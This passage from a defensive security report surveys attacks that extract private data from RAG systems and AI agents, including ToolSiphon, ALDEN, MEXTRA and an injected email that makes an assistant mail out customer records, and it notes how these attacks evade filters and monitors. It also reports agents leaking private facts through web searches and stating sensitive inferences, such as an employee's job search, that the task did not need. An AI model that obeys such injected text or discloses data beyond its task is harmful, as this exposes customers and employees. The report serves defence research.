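- If a topic appears in a passage the attacker already had, its score drops to max(0, *r* − *γ*), where *γ* is a penalty.
- All other scores stay the same.

The attack favours topics with high scores and stops when every score reaches zero. The attacker can't see the index, but can tell from the falling scores which parts have little left to extract. The attack runs on a home computer with freely available models.

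Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, added an estimate of how much of the collection each topic takes up, and steered new questions towards topics the attack had neglected. They compared ALDEN with earlier attacks, giving each one 250 questions. These are the results for a medical collection and a GPT-4 model:

| Attack | Different chunks recovered | Questions that exposed personal identifiers |
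|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 153 | 16.6% |
| Zhenting Qi and colleagues | 375 | 7.1% |
| RAG-Thief | 395 | 5.9% |
| Pirates of the RAG | 486 | 13.0% |
| ALDEN | 636 | 91.9% |

The system retrieved three chunks per question, so 250 questions could return at most 750, and ALDEN came fairly close to that limit with 636 different chunks. Lyu and colleagues also report a total of 1,284 leaked chunks for ALDEN, including repeats, but that is more than the system could have retrieved, so the count of different chunks is safer to use. The medical dataset has about 200,000 dialogues, and if the researchers indexed all of them, 636 chunks would be well under 1% of the source data.

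ALDEN's obvious weakness is that each of its questions contains an explicit instruction to reveal the retrieved text, which a filter can look for.

### How well defences protect plain RAG

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) tests six attacks against four defences under the same conditions, using collections of medical conversations, company emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries. The six attacks do not include ALDEN.

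One defence used a language model to reject questions that seemed intended to extract data. It blocked most attempts by the five attacks that used open commands to repeat text, but it failed against IKEA, an attack that uses natural questions about one topic after another. However, IKEA's questions mostly produced paraphrases. In a test on Vietnamese medical data, the wording of the answers overlapped with the retrieved text by about 2% for IKEA and 99% for DGEA, an attack that uses commands to copy.

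The most protective defence was a similarity threshold, which discards any retrieved record that doesn't match the question closely enough. DGEA builds its questions out of odd strings of words, and their similarity scores clustered around 0.2, compared with around 0.4 for IKEA and CopyBreak, a later version of RAG-Thief. A threshold of 0.3 therefore weakened DGEA much more than the other two. Thresholds of 0.5 and above stopped nearly all extraction, but they also discarded many records that honest users needed.

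The benchmark's main retrieval score needs careful reading. It divides the number of different records retrieved by the total number retrieved, including repeats:

score = different records retrieved / all records retrieved

| Attack | Score with no defence | Score with a similarity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

IKEA scores higher with the threshold than without it, but the score can rise even as the number of stolen records falls, because a threshold that removes many repeats shrinks the denominator. Anyone judging a defence by this kind of percentage also needs the number of stolen records.

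### What changes when an agent runs the search

Unlike plain RAG, an agent chooses a tool and writes its own search terms, and both steps hinder an attacker. Suppose the salesperson wants to copy the contracts in the document index. The assistant might search the mailbox instead, because it also contains messages about contracts. Even if the assistant picks the right index, it might reduce each long, carefully varied question to "contract renewal", so the salesperson would keep getting the same few contracts.

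Zang and colleagues found that their attack recovered only 17% of the records on average without either of the techniques they developed to overcome the two obstacles. They didn't run the same attacks on the same data without an agent, so their results don't show how much protection the agent itself provides.

### ToolSiphon

Their full attack, ToolSiphon, appeared in August 2026. The attacker asks questions and sees only the final answers, not the tool calls or the agent's instructions. To reach the right tool, ToolSiphon words its questions around whatever sets that tool apart from similar ones. To keep the agent from shortening different questions into the same search, it puts exact names and other details from earlier answers into new questions. Short, specific terms like these are more likely to end up in the agent's search.

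The researchers gave an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash ten tools, two of which resembled the target. They tested three types of target (RAG indexes, databases and search engines) with two datasets for each. Each target held 200 records, and the attacker could ask 200 questions. A record counted as recovered if a language model judged that the attacker's copy described the same record and kept its core information.

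ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records when the attacker knew the other tools' descriptions, and 66.3% when the attacker had to guess them. Zang and colleagues compared it with six other methods, including ordinary questions, a direct request for all the records, RAG-Thief and IKEA. The best of the six, a version of IKEA given the same information about the tools as ToolSiphon, recovered 47.0% and 42.2% in the same two cases, and found little new after 50 to 70 questions.

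Wording that singled out the target produced accurate copies but recovered only 29% of the records by itself. Reusing details from earlier answers recovered 57% but mixed in material from other tools. Databases were the hardest to copy, and adding search fields or strictly limiting what the agent could enter in them lowered recovery by about seven percentage points.

The defences helped only partly. A filter for suspicious words such as "copy" reduced recovery of the medical records from 82% to 77%, because ToolSiphon's questions rarely contain such words. A language model that checked each question for signs of extraction did better but still let the attack through. An instruction telling the agent to refuse extraction requests had the largest effect of the general defences:

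| Target | No defence | Instruction to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records, RAG index | 82% | 58% |
| Marketing emails, database | 59% | 42% |
| Legal texts, search engine | 74% | 63% |

ToolSiphon also worked on private test agents that the researchers built on three commercial platforms, where every agent had a similar instruction. Each of these defences checks one question or answer at a time, but the attack shows up across the whole series of exchanges.

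### Extraction from an agent's memory

An agent that learns from past tasks may store what earlier users asked. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested an attack called MEXTRA on two agents, each with one memory shared by all its users. One agent helped clinicians search health records, and the other shopped online. Each memory held 200 past requests, which the agent used as examples when it handled a new one.

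With 30 questions, the attacker recovered 50 of the 55 stored requests that the health agent retrieved in response, and 26 of the 27 that the shopping agent retrieved. The shopping agent doesn't write answers, so the attacker had it type the old requests into the shop's search box, which a filter on the agent's answers would have missed.

The memory's settings also affected how much leaked. The attacker recovered 50 stored requests when the health agent compared requests by spelling, but only 20 when it compared them by meaning. Larger memories leaked more requests but a smaller share of the total, rising from 31 of 50 to 59 of 500.

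The MEXTRA researchers proposed giving each user a separate memory but didn't test it. This should stop the attack, because one user's questions could no longer retrieve another's requests. But a new user's agent would start without examples, and nobody would benefit from problems a colleague had already solved. To make up for this, a company could keep a shared set of examples that someone has checked and stripped of personal details.

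Keeping each user's memories separate doesn't protect them from the tools an agent calls. In *Isolated but Exposed* (July 2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues tested whether a malicious tool could collect a user's memories from an agent that kept users apart. The tool recovered 47% of 200 stored records after users' requests had triggered it 20 times, and 80% after 200 times. An instruction not to send private data reduced the 80% to 32.5%. Gao and colleagues recommend that the platform limit each tool to the kinds of memory it is authorised to receive. Tools may then give less personalised results, and users may have to re-enter some details.

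### Query limits

The arithmetic behind a query limit is simple. If each search returns at most *k* records and the agent runs at most *s* searches per question, copying a collection of *N* records takes at least

*N* / (*k* × *s*) questions.

Suppose the company assistant's document index holds 100,000 chunks and each search returns five. With one search per question, a user would need at least 20,000 questions to retrieve them all, or 200 days at a limit of 100 a day. But the assistant can run twelve searches per question, which cuts the minimum to 1,667 questions, or 17 days. The limit should therefore count searches or retrieved records as well as questions.

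Attackers usually need more questions than this minimum because their searches overlap. If each question retrieved *k* records at random, the expected number of different records after *n* questions would be

*N* × [1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ].

For MEXTRA's 30 questions, this gives about 91 records for the health agent and 73 for the shopping agent, but the agents actually retrieved 55 and 27. A more careful attacker can get much closer to the higher figures. When the researchers added varied product terms to 50 questions for the shopping agent, it retrieved 84 different records instead of 35, so a limit based on a less careful attack will be too loose.

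Query limits protect large collections much better than small ones. ToolSiphon needed 200 questions to copy most of a 200-record collection, and a busy employee could easily ask that many in a month. A strict limit would mostly affect people who use the assistant all day, such as support staff, so it makes sense to set limits by role and let a manager raise them. Limits also have to apply to each person across all their sessions, or an attacker can start a new chat to get around them. Even then, several people could split the questions among themselves and each stay under the limit.

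### Shorter answers

An assistant can summarise what it finds and include only what the question needs. In the benchmark by Qi and colleagues, this greatly reduced copying. On the Vietnamese medical data, the overlap between the answers DGEA obtained and the retrieved text fell from 99% to 13%. But Lyu and colleagues found that summarising documents before the model answered barely changed how many chunks ALDEN recovered.

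The benchmark used an instruction to the model to give only what was necessary to answer the question, while Lyu and colleagues shortened the documents beforehand. The 13% figure also measures shared wording, and a summary can convey a fact without repeating its original wording. Shorter answers are therefore a reasonable way to protect a textbook or a research report, whose value is largely in the text. They do much less to protect a price list, because a price can't be shortened.

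When the assistant summarizes documents instead of quoting them, honest users lose the exact wording. Someone checking a contract may need the whole clause because a summary could leave out an important exception. To avoid this, the assistant can name the document and let the employee open it in the company's document system, which can apply its own permissions and download limits. This takes longer but avoids the risk of summary errors.

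### Similarity checks across a session

A system can also compare a user's questions with one another to see how much of the collection they cover. Broad coverage is a better warning sign than repetition, because honest users tend to return to the same few subjects and good extraction attacks use varied questions. When Qi and colleagues made each new question differ from the earlier ones, all six attacks retrieved a larger share of new records.

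Zang and colleagues provide a useful comparison. They put two public sets of medical questions to the same 200-record tool that ToolSiphon had attacked:

| Source of questions | Records recovered with 200 questions | Records recovered with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| HealthQA, public health questions | 48 | 78 |
| MedQA, expert-level questions | 82 | 106 |
| ToolSiphon | 164 | Not tested |

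An alarm set at 100 records would have caught ToolSiphon, but only after it had copied half the collection. The HealthQA questions would never have set off the alarm, and the MedQA questions would have set it off after somewhere between 500 and 1,000 questions. This example is only a rough guide because the table counts records that someone could reconstruct from the answers, while a real alarm would probably count every record the agent retrieved, which could be many more. The question sets also come from many people, so they may cover a wider range of topics than one employee's questions would.

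Zang and colleagues call for defences that track what a user has learned over many questions, but they didn't test one. A company would have to use its own logs to decide when such a defence should raise an alarm. The company should expect false alarms from auditors and new employees, who have good reasons to read widely, so a person should look at the account before anyone blocks it. The company would also have to keep a record of what each employee asks, which is sensitive and needs a deletion date.

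### Separate indexes

Splitting a collection among several tools can look like a strong defence. When Zang and colleagues replaced the two tools that resembled the target with others that had the same function but held different records, ToolSiphon's average recovery from the target fell from 72% to 23%.

Most of that protection may not be real. With three equivalent tools, the agent would probably send about a third of the questions to each, and a third of 72% is 24%. If the lookalikes leaked at the same rate as the target, the attacker would have extracted about as many records in total. Zang and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants the content from any source can keep everything. The lookalikes would also make the agent less useful to honest users, because it couldn't tell which tool held the answer.

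Separate indexes help when each is open to a different group of people. The company could put each region's current prices in a separate index and let salespeople search only their own region's. The departing salesperson could still copy that region's prices, but not the rest. The company would have to update permissions whenever someone changed jobs, and a salesperson with a customer in two regions would need a colleague's help or temporary access to the other region's index.

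## Preventing leaks when nobody is attacking

An agent can leak private data even when the user is honest and every document is genuine. It may read a confidential file and then run web searches that reveal its contents. It may also combine harmless facts from several tools into a sensitive conclusion and include that conclusion in an answer that didn't need it. Injection filters don't prevent either leak because there are no hostile instructions to find.

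### Web searches that reveal private documents

Anything the agent puts in a web search leaves the company. Microsoft says 365 Copilot sends Bing a few search terms instead of the user's whole prompt, and a document can influence those terms if the user has it open or refers to it. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user mentions a possible acquisition of Fabrikam and asks about the company's finances and strategy. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials" and leaves out the acquisition. In another, a user asks what a colleague decided about shipping a product. Copilot sends Bing the colleague's name and the subject of the decision, although only internal files could contain the answer.

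Microsoft removes user and company identifiers from these searches and promises not to use them for advertising or for training AI models. But its usual data protection addendum doesn't cover them, nor do its commitments on US health privacy law and keeping European data in Europe. Removing identifiers also protects little when the search itself names the company.

Research agents carry more risk because they may search for ten minutes or longer with nobody watching. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, ChatGPT can use information from connected apps in its web searches. Those searches went to Bing and Shopify.

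Parties other than the search provider may also see the data an agent sends. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes tool operators who provide their service correctly but keep the data they receive, and others who link data from several calls into a profile. Searches can also reach strangers by accident. In 2025 the consultant Jason Packer found about 200 entries resembling ChatGPT prompts, some of them very personal, in Google Search Console, which shows website owners the searches that brought up their sites. According to heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, OpenAI said it had fixed an error affecting a small number of searches, but did not confirm that the entries were ChatGPT prompts.

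### How three harmless searches can reveal an acquisition

Suppose the company assistant can search the web, and an executive asks it to finish a confidential plan to buy Halden Pumps, an invented manufacturer. The assistant reads the plan and makes three searches:

1. Halden Pumps annual accounts
2. Halden Pumps largest shareholders
3. turnover threshold for merger review

A supplier might check the financial accounts before offering credit, a journalist might look up the shareholders, and a law student might look up the threshold. But someone who sees all three searches come from the company's account within a few minutes can guess what the company is planning. Researchers call this the mosaic effect.

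Some invented numbers make the effect clearer. Say an observer initially sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company plans to buy Halden, and each search is 20 times as likely if it does. If the searches are otherwise independent, the odds after *n* searches are

(1/999) × 20ⁿ.

The probability that a purchase is planned rises to about 2% after one search, 29% after two and 89% after three. A filter that checks each search separately would block none of them.

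### What MosaicLeaks found

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of leakage with 1,001 research tasks. Each task is a chain of questions, and each answer supplies a detail for a later question. Some answers are in invented companies' internal documents, and others are on public web pages. In one task, the agent learns from a company's files that unauthorised access attempts fell by 20%, then has to find a security firm that reported the same percentage in a different context. Few users would ask this, but it forces the agent to search the web with a private fact in its memory.

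A language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, played the observer. It saw every web search in order, but none of the private documents or the agent's answers. The researchers measured three kinds of leakage:

| Measure | What the observer has to do |
|---|---|
| Intent leakage | Guess what the agent is researching |
| Answer leakage | Correctly answer a question about the private documents |
| Full-information leakage | State a true private fact without seeing any questions |

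They also report an overall rate, which counts partly correct answers and facts but leaves out guesses about the research question. These are the results for 344 test tasks:

| Model | Tasks solved | Intent | Answer | Full information | Overall | Overall, with privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.7% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 45.8% | 15.4% | 10.4% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
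| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 14.1% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 14.6% | 42.9% | 34.8% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 63.6% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

Gemma solved the most tasks and leaked the least, so good research doesn't have to reveal private facts. The privacy prompt, which warned the agent that outsiders might see its searches, helped Gemma a lot but didn't help StepFun. It seems to have worked mainly by making agents search the web less rather than by changing what they wrote.

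Some searches leaked private data largely on their own, rather than through the mosaic effect. One search contained both the company's name and the private figure. Agents also searched the web for facts about the company that were in its own files. A rule that sends questions about the company only to internal sources would prevent many of these searches with little downside.

The rates are probably higher than a company would see in ordinary use. Gurung and colleagues rejected questions when a model's trial searches didn't include the linking detail, and their observer saw every search from one task. A real observer might see only some of a task's searches, mixed with other people's.

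### Training the agent and rewriting its searches

Training a Qwen3-4B agent only to find the right documents raised the share of tasks it solved from 48.7% to 59.3%, but also raised overall leakage from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained model made about twice as many web searches, which gave the observer more searches to draw inferences from.

Gurung and colleagues then added a privacy penalty to the training. A classifier estimates the probability *P* that a set of searches leaks something. Let *w* be the latest batch of searches and *W* the recent searches including *w*. The penalty is the larger of these two values:

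direct = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

mosaic = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5))

Suppose the two Halden searches together score 0.4, the merger search scores 0.1 alone, and all three score 0.9. The direct penalty for the merger search is zero, but the mosaic penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The agent therefore learns to avoid a search that would be harmless by itself but is revealing when combined with the other two.

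With this penalty, the model solved 58.1% of tasks and leaked in 6.5%. With only the direct penalty, leakage was 15.1%. The model still made more web searches than before training, but only 16.8% of them named the company, down from 42.9%.

A company that can't train its own model can have a program edit each search before it leaves. The researchers tested one program that removed names and other details the agent had seen in private files, and another that removed every name, date, figure or similar detail it recognised. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved, then overall leakage:

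| Qwen3-4B | No editing | Details from private files removed | All recognised details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% / 34.0% | 48.8% / 11.6% | 42.5% / 3.8% |
| After privacy training | 58.1% / 6.5% | 57.5% / 2.0% | 52.6% / 1.1% |

Removing details from private files is the better first step because it cut leakage by about two thirds without reducing the number of tasks solved.

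Neither remedy would do enough for the Halden plan, because the research question is the secret. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced StepFun as observer and judge on 100 tasks, it identified the research question in 75.7% of them, even after the agent's privacy training. StepFun's figure was 19.0%, though Opus may have marked the guesses more generously. Still, the low overall rate would falsely reassure someone planning an acquisition. Deleting "Halden Pumps" from the search for its accounts would hide the target, but the search would no longer find the accounts. A stored copy of a whole industry's accounts would let the assistant look up Halden's without revealing to anyone which company it was researching.

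### Finishing web research before opening private files

OpenAI's *Deep research* recommends working in phases when the data is sensitive. The agent first researches the public web without access to private sources. A second call then opens the private sources but has no web access. The web searches end before the agent reads the private files, so nothing in those files can influence a search. This separation is more dependable than training or rewriting, provided that ordinary code enforces it and the second phase has no other way to send data out.

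The user's request can still leak. If the executive's first message describes the plan to buy Halden, the agent has the plan in its context before it opens a file. To avoid this, the executive would have to ask a more general question, such as one about the finances of several pump makers.

Some work also can't be done with all the web searches first. Of the 790 MosaicLeaks tasks that need both private documents and the web, only 81 put all the web questions first. The benchmark favours tasks in which a web search depends on a private fact, so the share of tasks that can follow this order is probably higher in ordinary work. Microsoft offers a simpler separation for Copilot. An administrator can turn off web search in Work mode and leave it on in Web mode.

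When an agent has to search after reading private data, a person or a monitor should review that search together with the earlier searches. OpenAI suggests using a language model as the monitor, but its sample prompt gives the model one tool call at a time, so the model could easily approve all three Halden searches. The classifier from MosaicLeaks judges searches as a set. It caught 76.3% of the leaking sets in its test data, but 37.5% of its alarms were false. It is reliable enough to guide training, but not to be the only check on a confidential plan.

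### Combining tool results into a secret

An agent can also leak a secret that wasn't in any of the files it read. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It works out that the employee may be looking for another job and says so in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

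Let *I* be the user's request, *O* the set of results from the tools and *S* the conclusion. Qiao and colleagues count a case as a leak by combination when it meets three conditions:

1. *S* is sensitive.
2. No single result *o*ᵢ supports it: (*I*, {*o*ᵢ}) ⊬ *S*.
3. Some set *M* of two or more results does: (*I*, *M*) ⊢ *S*.

The symbol ⊢ here means that reviewers, mostly language models, judged the evidence strong enough for a confident conclusion. It doesn't require a logical proof.

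The researchers built 1,000 tasks that could be completed without stating *S*. Each task offered six tools. Two to five of them each returned both information the task needed and a fragment of the secret, and the rest were irrelevant. The model chose tools from their descriptions, received stored results and wrote an answer. An answer that stated or clearly implied *S* counted as a leak.

| Model | Answers that leaked | Tasks completed | Combined score |
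|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 98.2% | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.6% | 98.8% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.4% | 96.1% | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 97.2% | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.0% | 99.0% | 18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 98.7% | 17.2 |

With reasoning turned off, the models completed 98.0% of tasks on average and leaked the secret in 88.6%. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the secret required two tools to 93.4% when it required five. Turning reasoning on for four of the models lowered leakage in their answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but the secret also appeared in 82.4% of the reasoning texts. In 11% of cases it appeared only there, so a product that displays or logs reasoning needs to protect that text too.

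The 88.6% suggests that models rarely leave out conclusions the task didn't need, but it doesn't mean that nine in ten real tasks would cause harm. Qiao and colleagues put a secret in every task and counted its appearance in an answer without asking whether the reader was entitled to know it. Some of the secrets, unlike a job search, are also things many users wouldn't recognise as sensitive. In the paper's worked example, the secret is that a person's network trace contains packet-addressing signals.

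### What the combined score hides

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the completion rate *C* and the non-disclosure rate *D*, which is the share of answers that don't leak:

*H* = 2*CD* / (*C* + *D*)

An agent that completes 90% of tasks and avoids disclosure in 40% scores

2 × 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

The ordinary average would be 65%. The harmonic mean is stricter because it stays closer to the lower rate, and an agent that refuses every task scores zero. But a score of 55% can make an agent that leaks in 60% of tasks sound tolerable. An agent with the two rates reversed, which completes 40% of tasks and leaks in only 10%, gets the same score. A hospital would probably choose the second agent, while someone organising public documents might prefer the first.

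The score also doesn't measure how often the agent does a task both completely and safely. With rates of 90% and 40%, that share could be anywhere from 30% to 40%, depending on how many safe answers were also complete. Anyone comparing agents should ask for this share along with both rates.

### Keeping unnecessary conclusions out of answers

Qiao and colleagues tried three prompts that told models to disclose only what the task, its context or privacy law required, but these helped only a little. The largest drop in leakage was from 89.4% to 86.7% with reasoning off, and from 81.4% to 69.8% with reasoning on.

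Training worked better, but most of the leakage remained. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on safe answers, then on pairs that contrasted a safe answer with one that leaked, gave too much detail or refused needlessly. On 500 separate tasks, leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, and task completion fell from 98.8% to 97.4%. They tested this training on only one model.

Even when each tool is restricted to the data it needs, an agent can reveal private information by combining the tools' results. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares this to an old database problem in which several permitted queries together reveal a protected fact. Its suggestions include limiting data to a stated purpose, labelling data as it moves between tools, and having a person approve high-risk conclusions, though it presents these as research directions rather than settled solutions.

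A developer can still reduce the data an agent can combine. An expense report needs the date and amount of a lunch, but not the employee's search history or the guest's employer. Removing whole tools won't always work, since every tool in Qiao's benchmark that held part of a secret also held something the task required. In such cases, the developer has to make the tool return fewer fields.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) also notes that excessive disclosure is often concentrated in tickets, notifications, shared notes and handoffs between teams. It calculates a disclosure rate for each tool by dividing the number of forbidden details disclosed by the number of opportunities to disclose one. If an agent calls a ticketing tool ten times, with five details to withhold each time, and discloses eight in total, the tool's rate is 8/50, or 16%. Developers can use these rates to decide which tool to restrict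 first. In the company assistant, the email to the account manager could have fixed fields for the renewal date and open complaints, with no free-text box where the model could add its own conclusions about the customer.

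## Restricting retrieval and controlling where data may flow

Fixed fields limit what the model can add to one email. A company can also limit what reaches the model, and use ordinary code to check where each piece of data may go before the agent acts.

### Checking permissions before the model sees the results

An assistant that searches with its own account can open documents its users can't. In permission-aware retrieval, the index stores a list of permitted readers with each chunk, and every search includes the identity of the employee who asked. The retriever then considers only the chunks this employee may read. A filter of this kind completely blocked Zang and colleagues' attack. Instructing the model not to reveal forbidden passages is a poor substitute, because the passages are already in its input.

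The filter should run before the ranking. Suppose the retriever picks the five closest passages and a program then removes four that the employee isn't allowed to read. The model gets one passage, even if a dozen permitted ones ranked slightly lower. Filtering first gives it the five closest permitted passages.

The reader lists in the index are copies, so they go out of date. Someone who left the personnel team this morning may still find salary files until the next update. Checking the final five chunks against the live document store prevents this but adds five lookups per search.

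Files are harder to protect than databases. A database can restrict access to individual rows and columns, but Lahjouji and Colaco note that spreadsheets, logs and similar files usually have no access rules of their own, so an agent that can open one can read all of it. Exporting the customer table to a spreadsheet for the assistant would create a copy without the table's restrictions.

### Credentials for one task

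Even with a perfect filter, the agent can read everything its user can read, which for a salesperson may be the whole customer database. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends tying access to the task instead. When an employee makes a request, the system creates a token that records the employee, the agent and the purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a particular resource and action. The software keeps these credentials out of the model's context, so no injected instruction can make the model reveal them.

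For the customer call, the assistant might get one credential to read a single customer's records for 15 minutes and another to send one email to the account manager. A hijacked assistant could then expose one customer's records instead of thousands of customers' records.

The system has to choose these limits before the agent reads any outside text, so they will sometimes be too narrow. For example, an employee who asks whether other customers have made the same complaint needs a wider search. OpenAI advises pausing for a new decision in such cases rather than silently widening access. It also warns that stopping a task may leave its credentials valid, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way, so a security team must be able to do both.

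### Replacing private values with placeholders

A task may require a private value that the model itself doesn't need to know. To look up a patient's test results, the database needs the patient's number, but the model only has to show where the number goes. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, built a system around this idea:

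1. A program on the company's own computers finds private values in the retrieved text and replaces each one with a placeholder, such as h7.
2. The remote model reads the altered text and writes a tool call that contains h7.
3. The local program puts the real value back and runs the call.
4. The local program replaces any private values in the result before the model sees it.

The researchers compared this with ordinary masking, which never restores the values. These are the results for an agent that queries health records, using a DeepSeek model:

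| Method | Trials that sent a private value to the model's provider | Attempts that ran successfully |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 78.5% | 97.8% |
| Ordinary masking | 0.3% | 59.3% |
| Placeholders for whole fields | 0.3% | 61.7% |
| Placeholders for private values only | 1.0% | 92.3% |

Replacing only the private part of a field worked better because it left the structure of the surrounding query visible to the model. Restoring the values raised the share of tasks the agent answered correctly from 4.8% to 84.2%.

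On a shopping agent, the same method still exposed private values in 7% to 12% of trials, depending on the model. The audit detected only exact or near-exact copies, so it would have missed a value that the provider could infer from the surrounding text.

Placeholders protect data from the company that runs the remote model, but they don't stop a hijacked agent from leaking it. If a planted instruction makes the model write an email to a stranger with the placeholder h7 in the body, the local program will restore the real value just before sending, unless it checks the recipient.

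### Why permissions fail when the agent has its victim's rights

Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing a company's assistant to look up customer records and email them to the stranger. The assistant reads the email while working for a salesperson, and obeys. The database allows the lookup because the salesperson may read the records, and the mail server allows the message because the salesperson may send email. Both systems check permissions correctly, but the data still reaches the stranger.

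Narrow credentials reduce the damage, but many legitimate tasks involve both reading records and sending mail. To block this particular email, the system would have to detect that a stranger's text prompted it and that the stranger has no right to the records.

### Labelling every item

Information-flow control keeps track of exactly that. In the version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, every item carries a trust label and a list of permitted readers. An item is untrusted if an outsider could have written it. When the agent combines items *x* and *y*, the result takes the lower trust, and only people who may read both parts may read the result:

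trust(*x*, *y*) = the lower of trust(*x*) and trust(*y*)

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of the two. For the stranger's email, the labels might look like this, assuming that staff wrote everything in the customer records:

| Item | Trust | Permitted readers |
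|---|---|---|
| The salesperson's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted | Salesperson, stranger |
| The customer records | Trusted | Salesperson, account manager |
| Anything the model writes after reading all three | Untrusted | Salesperson |

Before the assistant sends mail, code applies two checks. The trust check requires that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come only from trusted data. Here they came from a model that had read the stranger's email, so the check fails. The reader check requires that every recipient be allowed to read the content. The stranger isn't allowed to read the records, so this check fails too.

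Neither check depends on recognising an attack. The stranger could reword the email a thousand times and the labels would stay the same.

### How labels spread until useful work stops

The same rules can block the task the company bought the assistant for. For example, a salesperson asks it to summarise a customer's records and recent messages and send the summary to the account manager. The trust check fails because the model has read messages from outside the company. The reader check also fails, because the customer wrote only to the salesperson and so the account manager isn't a permitted reader of the summary.

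Labels get stricter as an agent combines more data, so long tasks are the most likely to get stuck. One remedy, proposed in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), is to relax the rule for sending so that a message can go out if it passes either check. The account manager could then receive the summary because the salesperson, whom the system trusts, named them as the recipient.

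This works only if the model that decides to send the message hasn't read the customer's messages. Something else has to read them.

### Design patterns that keep outside text away from decisions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to do this, guided by the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

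| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through retrieved text |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document wrongly included or left out |
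| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Distort the text that the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, and the system runs it on the outside data | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Plant instructions in the search results |

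The action selector is the safest but would be almost useless for preparing a customer call, because the assistant couldn't read what it found. Map-reduce suits tasks like finding every overdue invoice. Each model is given one file and can answer only yes or no, so a hostile file can at worst be wrongly added to the list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect that an email and calendar assistant would lose little usefulness by planning in advance, since its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks, and their results support this for office work. The right actions depended on what the agent found in only 5% of the workspace tasks, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in Slack.

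A fixed plan suits research tasks less well. A RAG agent is useful because it chooses each search based on the last one, and a fixed plan prevents that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the database-querying agent in their example can no longer look at its results and judge whether they are enough.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code patterns with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism in *CaMeLoT*. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the retrieved data, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the customer call, a simplified version might be:

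```
messages = search_mail(customer)
record   = query_database(customer)
summary  = reader_model("Summarise for a call", messages, record)
send_mail(account_manager, summary)
```

The reader model has no tools and can only return text. An interpreter runs the program line by line and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the company's policies, which are small functions that allow or deny the call.

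The planning model finishes writing its plan before any message arrives, so a hostile message can change what the summary contains but can't add a fifth line that mails the records elsewhere.

### How FIDES works

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the step-by-step loop of an ordinary agent. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the text, or have a second model with no tools answer a question about the text.

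The planner may also need information before choosing its next step, such as whether the customer has complained. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, which leaves no room for an instruction. If that isn't enough, the planner can read the whole variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the trust check blocks later actions.

This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, because the planner can change its plan after seeing a result. It also gives the planner more chances to make a mistake. Opening one variable unnecessarily can prevent the assistant from finishing its task.

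### What the protection costs

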